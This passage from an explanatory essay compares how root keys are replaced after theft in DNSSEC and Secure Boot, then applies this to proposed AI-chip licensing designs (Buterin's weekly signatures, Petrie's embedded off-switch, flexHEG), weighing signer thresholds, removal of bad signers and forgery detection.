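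The 30-day wait in RFC 5011 makes such an attack harder, because the thief would have to show a resolver the false key for the whole period and block every genuine key set from reaching it. A state might manage this on a network it controls, but probably not across the whole internet. The wait doesn't solve the owner's problem, because the resolver still can't distinguish the genuine new key from a false one.

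### Preparing for a theft

The simplest solution is to install the replacement key before anyone needs it. From February 2025, resolvers that had accepted KSK-2024 trusted both root keys. If a thief had copied the old key, ICANN could have switched early to the new one, which those resolvers already trusted, and revoked the old one. This works only if the thief doesn't have the new key too. ICANN generated KSK-2024 in a new generation of hardware modules, but it held both keys, so a dishonest insider might have been able to misuse both.

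This protection will soon lapse temporarily. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027 and generate the next one, KSK-2027, on 30 April. Resolvers could not trust KSK-2024 until more than nine months after it was generated. If KSK-2027 takes as long, resolvers will have no spare root key until early 2028.

Secure Boot deals with theft differently, because a higher key can authorize changes to a lower one. If someone stole the key that signs the Windows boot loader, Microsoft could use its key exchange key to add a successor and forbid the old certificate. It would have to replace the boot manager on each machine before forbidding the old certificate, or the machine would no longer start. If someone stole Microsoft's key exchange key, only the computer makers could remove it, with their platform keys. This could be slow, since Microsoft had years to collect the makers' signatures for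 the 2026 replacement and still missed some machines.

Whoever has the private half of a machine's platform key can install a new key exchange key and use it to allow a bootkit. Because no key ranks above the platform key, a computer maker whose platform key leaks needs some other way to replace it, such as new firmware, and a way to prove that the firmware is genuine. The firmware security company Binarly (2025) described one such leak, which it called PKfail, and traced it to firmware code published on GitHub in January 2023.

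In an emergency, the operator also has to decide when to switch keys, which requires knowing which devices would fail. ICANN could postpone its switch in 2017 because it had readiness reports and faced no attacker. If it had faced one, it would have had to weigh a known danger against an outage of unknown size. Microsoft's method of adding new keys without deleting old ones avoids outages, but it leaves a stolen key working.

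Keys are hardest to replace on devices that are switched off or disconnected. A PC that stays off throughout 2026 will still start in 2028 and can accept a key update that its maker signed years earlier. But a resolver restored from an old backup that contains only the previous root key can't verify the current key set. Its operator has to install the new key from a software update or with a tool that IANA provides, as IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes.

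Those other routes have their own keys to maintain. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (October 2026) warned that certificates Windows computers use to recognise its update servers would expire in May and June 2027, and that administrators would need to take action on some versions of Windows. A computer that misses that change could lose the connection through which it would have received the new Secure Boot keys. An AI chip whose signers' keys were fixed at the factory could not accept a new key over any connection.

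## Three designs for AI chip authorization: could a bad signer be removed?

In three published designs, AI chips would stop working without signed permissions. Whether anyone could remove a bad signer depends on where the chip stores the signers' public keys and who can change them. Vitalik Buterin's essay specifies neither. James Petrie would build the keys permanently into the chip's circuitry. He and Onni Aarne also helped design a more flexible system, in which the signers themselves could approve a change of signers.

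### Buterin's three weekly signatures

*d/acc* describes AI hardware that runs only if three international bodies sign every week. Suppose that one of them, body C, becomes unreliable.

If C refuses to sign or loses its private key, all the hardware stops when the current week's authorization runs out. Buterin partly intends this, since the mechanism is meant to allow a worldwide pause, and each body can impose one alone. But the hardware stops whether C has found a real danger, lost its key in a fire or wants a concession in an unrelated dispute.

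A thief who copies C's key has only one of the three signatures, which is too few to run anything. But C loses its power to stop the hardware. If C refused to sign while A and B kept signing, the thief could supply C's signature and keep the machines running. Nothing would look wrong until C refused, because C would have signed every week before that.

Suppose everyone else agrees that C must be removed. The hardware requires all three signatures, so removing C without a successor would stop every machine, just as if C refused to sign. A successor, D, would need its public key in every machine in place of C's, and Buterin describes no way to put it there. C could instead give D its private key, which would require no change to the hardware. That might work for a friendly handover, although nobody could be sure that C hadn't kept a copy. It would be useless after a theft, because the thief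 would still have the key.

### How many signatures to require

If the hardware accepted any two of the three signatures, A and B could continue without C. This is a *k*-of-*n* threshold, under which a chip accepts an authorization if any *k* of the *n* designated signers have signed it. An attacker needs *k* keys to forge one. The chips stop if so many signers refuse, or lose their keys, that fewer than *k* are left. If *r* signers drop out, this happens when

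*n* − *r* < *k*, which means *r* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1

Some invented numbers show how the two risks pull against each other. Assume that in any year each signer has a 2% chance of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that thieves get at least two keys is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The first term covers exactly two thefts, which can happen in three ways, and the second covers three thefts. The same method gives the other figures:

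| Rule | Yearly risk of forgery | Yearly risk of stoppage | Bad signers it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 2.97% | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.03% | 1 |
| 1-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.001% | 2 |

The last column gives the largest number of signers that could turn bad without being able to forge an authorization or stop the chips. This is the smaller of *k* − 1 and *n* − *k*. A 2-of-3 scheme can tolerate one bad signer, but it can't tolerate a second until someone removes the first.

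The same inputs give an estimate of how much removal reduces the risk of forgery. Each signer has a 9.6% chance of having its key stolen within five years. If nobody replaces stolen keys, the five-year risk of forgery under 2-of-3 is about 2.6%. If someone discovers and replaces every stolen key at the end of each year, the risk is about 0.6%.

Real failures may well be correlated, which would make these figures far too optimistic. If all the signers bought the same model of hardware security module, one flaw in it could expose every key. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the risk of forgery under 3-of-3 rises from 0.0008% to about 0.5%, more than 600 times as high. Allied governments might also all refuse to sign at the same time.

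Lowering the threshold to 2-of-3 would change what Buterin's mechanism does, because two bodies would have to refuse before the hardware stopped. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention the opposite extreme, in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. They were worried about a state using an off-switch against its rivals, and under this rule a chip would stop only if every licensing state refused. But a single careless or dishonest state could keep any chip running.

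### The embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block would do some simple but necessary job, such as directing data to one part of the chip or another, and would stop doing it without a recent licence. It works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
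2. The chip sends out the nonces, probably through its owner, to whoever authorizes its use.
3. The authorizer signs each nonce with its private key. The result is a licence for that nonce alone.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key in its own circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
5. Every operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

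An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence and lets the block check that a licence is new without a clock, whereas Buterin's hardware would need a reliable way to track which week it was. But because every nonce is different, the authorizer has to sign a separate licence for each one. To estimate how often nonces might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

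No committee can review requests at that rate, so automated systems would need constant access to the private keys. An intruder who controlled those systems could obtain valid licences without stealing a key, as DigiNotar's intruder obtained certificates. Buterin's three bodies would each sign once a week, so they could keep their keys offline and bring people together to use them.

Petrie would put the public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the circuit pattern. He prefers this to writing the keys into the finished chip, which would let someone write the wrong ones by accident or on purpose. Mask ROM also leaves the published design with no way to change the keys. Destroying every copy of the private keys would permanently disable the chips. A thief with the private keys could produce unlimited valid licences.

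His remedies are meant to make these events less likely or less damaging. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are destroyed, though each backup gives a thief another target. To guard against theft, he suggests hardware security modules, strong physical protection and a quorum, so that several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys. He also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches and separately stored keys, the theft of one key would remove a tenth of the chips from the authorizer's control. None of these measures would restore control over a batch whose key had been stolen.

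Petrie would also include blocks that work differently, in case someone breaks the main signature algorithm. Some would share a secret key with the authorizer. Others would hold thousands of secret bits, and a valid licence would have to contain the bits that the nonce selected. This precaution might help more than he claims, because if the authorizer kept these secrets apart from the main private key, a thief with only that key could satisfy some of the chip's blocks but not all, and the chip still wouldn't work properly.

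### The earlier version in firmware

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had described a weaker mechanism that might reach existing chips within a year. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and permits a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, roughly a week's use for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Licences are numbered, and the chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than the last one it used.

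In this version the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. The chipmaker could therefore replace a bad regulator by releasing new firmware with a different key, and the chip's protection against returning to older firmware would prevent a return to the old key. Petrie doesn't describe this way of replacing a regulator, but it follows from his design.

However, the chip's owner has to install the new firmware. An owner using forged licences would have good reason not to, since the old firmware would keep accepting them. Petrie points out the same problem with security flaws, where a chip that last updated before a flawed release can use that release indefinitely. He proposes that chips report their firmware version in a signed statement, so a regulator could at least see which owners had updated, but a smuggler wouldn't send the statement.

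The chipmaker's signing key also becomes more powerful than the regulator's. A thief could use it to sign firmware with a false regulator's key or no licence check. Petrie thought that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets licences, because they would have a conflict of interest, but under his design they would still decide whose licences the chips accept.

To guard against leaked regulator keys, he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. This would limit sabotage as well as forgery. If one signature were enough, a thief with one regulator's key could make a licence with the highest possible number. If the thief got that licence into someone else's chip, the chip would then reject every genuine licence.

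### Approvers who must agree to their own removal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, proposed a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, through which all the chip's data would pass. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders, such as how much computation went into training a model. It could also require an operating licence, or enforce rules such as a limit on the size of training runs.

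The enforced rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware. In an appendix to the third part, Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement for changing the rules. A small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, would each have a public key put in the device during assembly. All of them would have to sign a new version of the rules. Each version would expire, for example after three months, and the device would then lock down unless it had a newer one. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current version.

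The appendix contains no procedure for changing the approvers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the study, says that an update could change which parties approve later updates and how many votes those updates need. Unlike the embedded off-switch, FlexHEG can therefore replace a signer without new hardware, but the existing approvers have to sign the update.

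Suppose A, B and C are the approvers and C has become dishonest. An update that deletes C's key needs all three signatures, so C can veto its own removal. If a majority can extend the current rules, A and B can keep the chips running, but C remains an approver and can veto every later change, including a fix for a security flaw. A thief who destroyed C's key would cause the same deadlock, even if C wanted to be replaced.

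Aarne and Petrie worry about a more dangerous version, in which a state could secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change, leaving only its rivals bound by the rules. By refusing to sign extensions as well, it could shut down its rivals' chips when the rules expire.

A bad signer could also abuse extensions. If one approver's signature is enough, that approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips prove which version they run, or keeping each approver's private key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions. They acknowledge limits to each. With three approvers and a majority rule, for instance, two could refuse an extension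 and demand concessions from the third.

They also consider a voting system in which *k* of *n* votes would be enough to pass new rules. A and B could then outvote C. But a majority could also act against a state that had done nothing wrong, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but the other *k* votes would still pass the change, so a state needs *n* − *k* + 1. With that many votes, it can also block its own removal.

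Some people might want every major state to have a veto, because they think nobody should develop very powerful AI without everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be easier to accept if chips fell back on a "baseline ruleset" when their rules expired. Small clusters of chips, or models the authorities had already approved, could then keep running, so a stoppage would do less damage and a bad approver would have less leverage. But the fallback rules would have to be almost perfect from the start, since nobody could force owners to accept a correction.

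### Who signs the change of signers?

One option is to let the chipmaker remove signers. It could act quickly, as Google does with Chrome's root store, and the signer could not veto its own removal. But a chipmaker is subject to its own country's laws. The United States government might order Nvidia to replace a signer the government disliked, and other states would probably not accept that risk in an international agreement.

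A design could also let the signers remove one another without unanimity. Suppose all three of Buterin's bodies must sign each week, but any two can replace the third. Two dishonest bodies, or a thief with two keys, could then replace the third with one they control and produce all three signatures. With the invented figures above, the yearly risk of forgery would be 0.12%, the same as under a plain 2-of-3 rule, instead of 0.0008%. If *m* signers can change the list and *k* can issue an authorization, an attacker needs to control only the smaller of *m* and *k*.

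With more signers, allowing removal without unanimous consent need not weaken the scheme. If any three of five signers can issue authorizations and any three can change the list of signers, three honest signers can remove two bad ones, and an attacker still needs three keys to issue authorizations or change the list. The difficulty is political, because three dishonest signers could remove two honest ones just as easily. A state with reason to fear being outvoted would be safer under a unanimity rule, although bad signers could then block their own removal.

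A separate group could hold keys that can only change the list of signers. For example, a change might require agreement from five of seven organisations that issue no licences. They would rarely need their keys, so they could keep them offline and use them at a public ceremony. A signer facing removal would have no vote. But anyone who gained control of five of these keys could replace all the signers at once, and there would also need to be a way to remove bad members of the group. At some level, the chip has to trust either a list that nobody can change or one that only its own members can change.

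The remaining choice is to let nobody change the keys, as in the embedded off-switch. No government or thief could then install its own signer, but a compromised key would work for as long as the chips are useful. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one comes out. The older chips could still run existing models after that.

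### Getting a removal to the chip

Even a properly signed order to remove a signer has to reach the chip, and the chip's owner controls what reaches it. Petrie uses licences that expire instead of an "off" signal because an owner could block the signal by shielding the chip and keeping it off the internet. An owner could block a removal order in the same way.

Petrie and Aarne's method for forcing rule updates would also work for removals. Each licence would state the lowest firmware version the chip may use. If version 8 removes signer C, the remaining signers can put "version 8 or later" in every new licence. An owner who doesn't install version 8 will have no valid licence once the current one runs out. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the files to it by hand.

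This works only while the chip still needs the honest signers. If a thief has fewer than *k* keys, every owner must eventually return to the honest signers for a licence and accept the removal with it. Once the thief has *k* keys, a dishonest owner can run on forged licences forever and never install version 8. A threshold therefore gives operators time to remove the first stolen key, but only if they discover the theft before the thief has *k* keys.

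As with certificates, removing a signer takes full effect only when the existing licences run out. Petrie noted in 2024 that owners might save up licences in case regulators stopped issuing them, and suggested that regulators ask for proof that a chip had used its old licences before granting more. Shorter licences make removal faster but also make a network failure or a late signature more disruptive.

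### Would anyone notice a forged authorization?

Buterin's shared signatures make forgery relatively easy to detect. A forged signature is useful only in a week when the real signer has refused, so any signature in its name that week must be false. Buterin's optional blockchain proof would force a key thief to publish the forgery instead of passing it privately to a single data centre. Publication would still not prove that the key was stolen, because a body that had secretly signed could claim that it was.

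Device-specific licences are much easier to abuse in secret. A chip owner with a stolen key could sign its own chips' nonces on site. The signatures would be valid, nobody else would receive a copy, and the real authorizer's records would show nothing unusual. To detect this, someone would have to find the chips, perhaps through an inspection or their electricity use, and notice that the authorizer had issued no licences for them.

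Honest signers would also have trouble proving their innocence. Petrie and colleagues observe that it is harder to prove that nobody issued a licence than to prove that someone did, because the licence itself is proof. A state might want to prove that it issued none if another state suspected it of secretly licensing chips that had supposedly gone missing. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from all the hardware that contains the private key. Such evidence can't cover copies of the key made by a thief, or by the state itself before it put the key into the approved hardware.

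If the chips accepted only publicly logged licences, much as browsers do with certificates, the authorizer could see every forgery. The published design for the embedded off-switch does not include this check. Under Petrie's assumptions, the log would grow by two billion entries a day unless one entry could cover many nonces. The log might also reveal how much computing each company was doing, which the companies would want to keep secret.

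### The case against building an off-switch

Nvidia opposes such controls altogether. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent weakness outside the user's control, which hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a United States government design from the 1990s that would have let the authorities listen to encrypted telephone calls. Researchers found serious flaws in that design. Reber rejected the comparison with phones that owners can disable remotely, because the owners choose to use that feature.

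Nvidia's argument has force, though the company has a commercial interest in making it, as foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can switch off. Destroying the keys for the embedded off-switch would disable the chips permanently, and Petrie accepts that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use. He expects chip designers to manage that risk with the methods they already use for other components. He also notes that the blocks would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which could worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected to prevent leaks.

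The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker because a licence check doesn't give the signer access to the user's data, and the main version of Petrie's block stores only public keys, so an attacker can't extract a secret from it. Having several independent signers would also avoid giving one organisation the power to run every chip. But with a 3-of-3 rule, any signer could stop every chip, and adding a way to replace signers would give attackers another target.

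Aarne and Petrie, who support flexHEG, propose other ways to limit abuse. They would apply enforcement only to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices, and would let every participating state inspect the design. They also argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they thought AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and in that case would impose some kind of control anyway. This may be true, but it doesn't show that an off-switch would be the safest kind of control.

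The technology is also unproven. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He discusses both the off-switch and flexHEG under on-chip metering, which he places among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes. He notes that the off-switch leaves its blocks exposed across the chip's surface, while flexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. He also describes Ramiah and colleagues' proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine licences with registers of chips and limits on computation. For states, he recommends hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

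Aarne and Petrie themselves think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules. In a simple model of two rival powers, they give a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and a value of *W* to winning an AI race. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first to break the agreement would win, breaking it pays only if

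*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1

With the illustrative values *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, *p* would have to be above 0.74. Under verification alone, a power that caught its rival cheating could immediately use its own chips without restriction, which would keep *p* near one half. Under enforced rules, that power's chips would stay locked while its rival's ran freely, so *p* could be much higher. The model leaves out a lot, and Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement without enforcement could collapse into a very fast race. But chips under such an agreement would run without anyone's permission, so it would not need signers, who could stop the chips by refusing to sign or unlock them if their keys were stolen.
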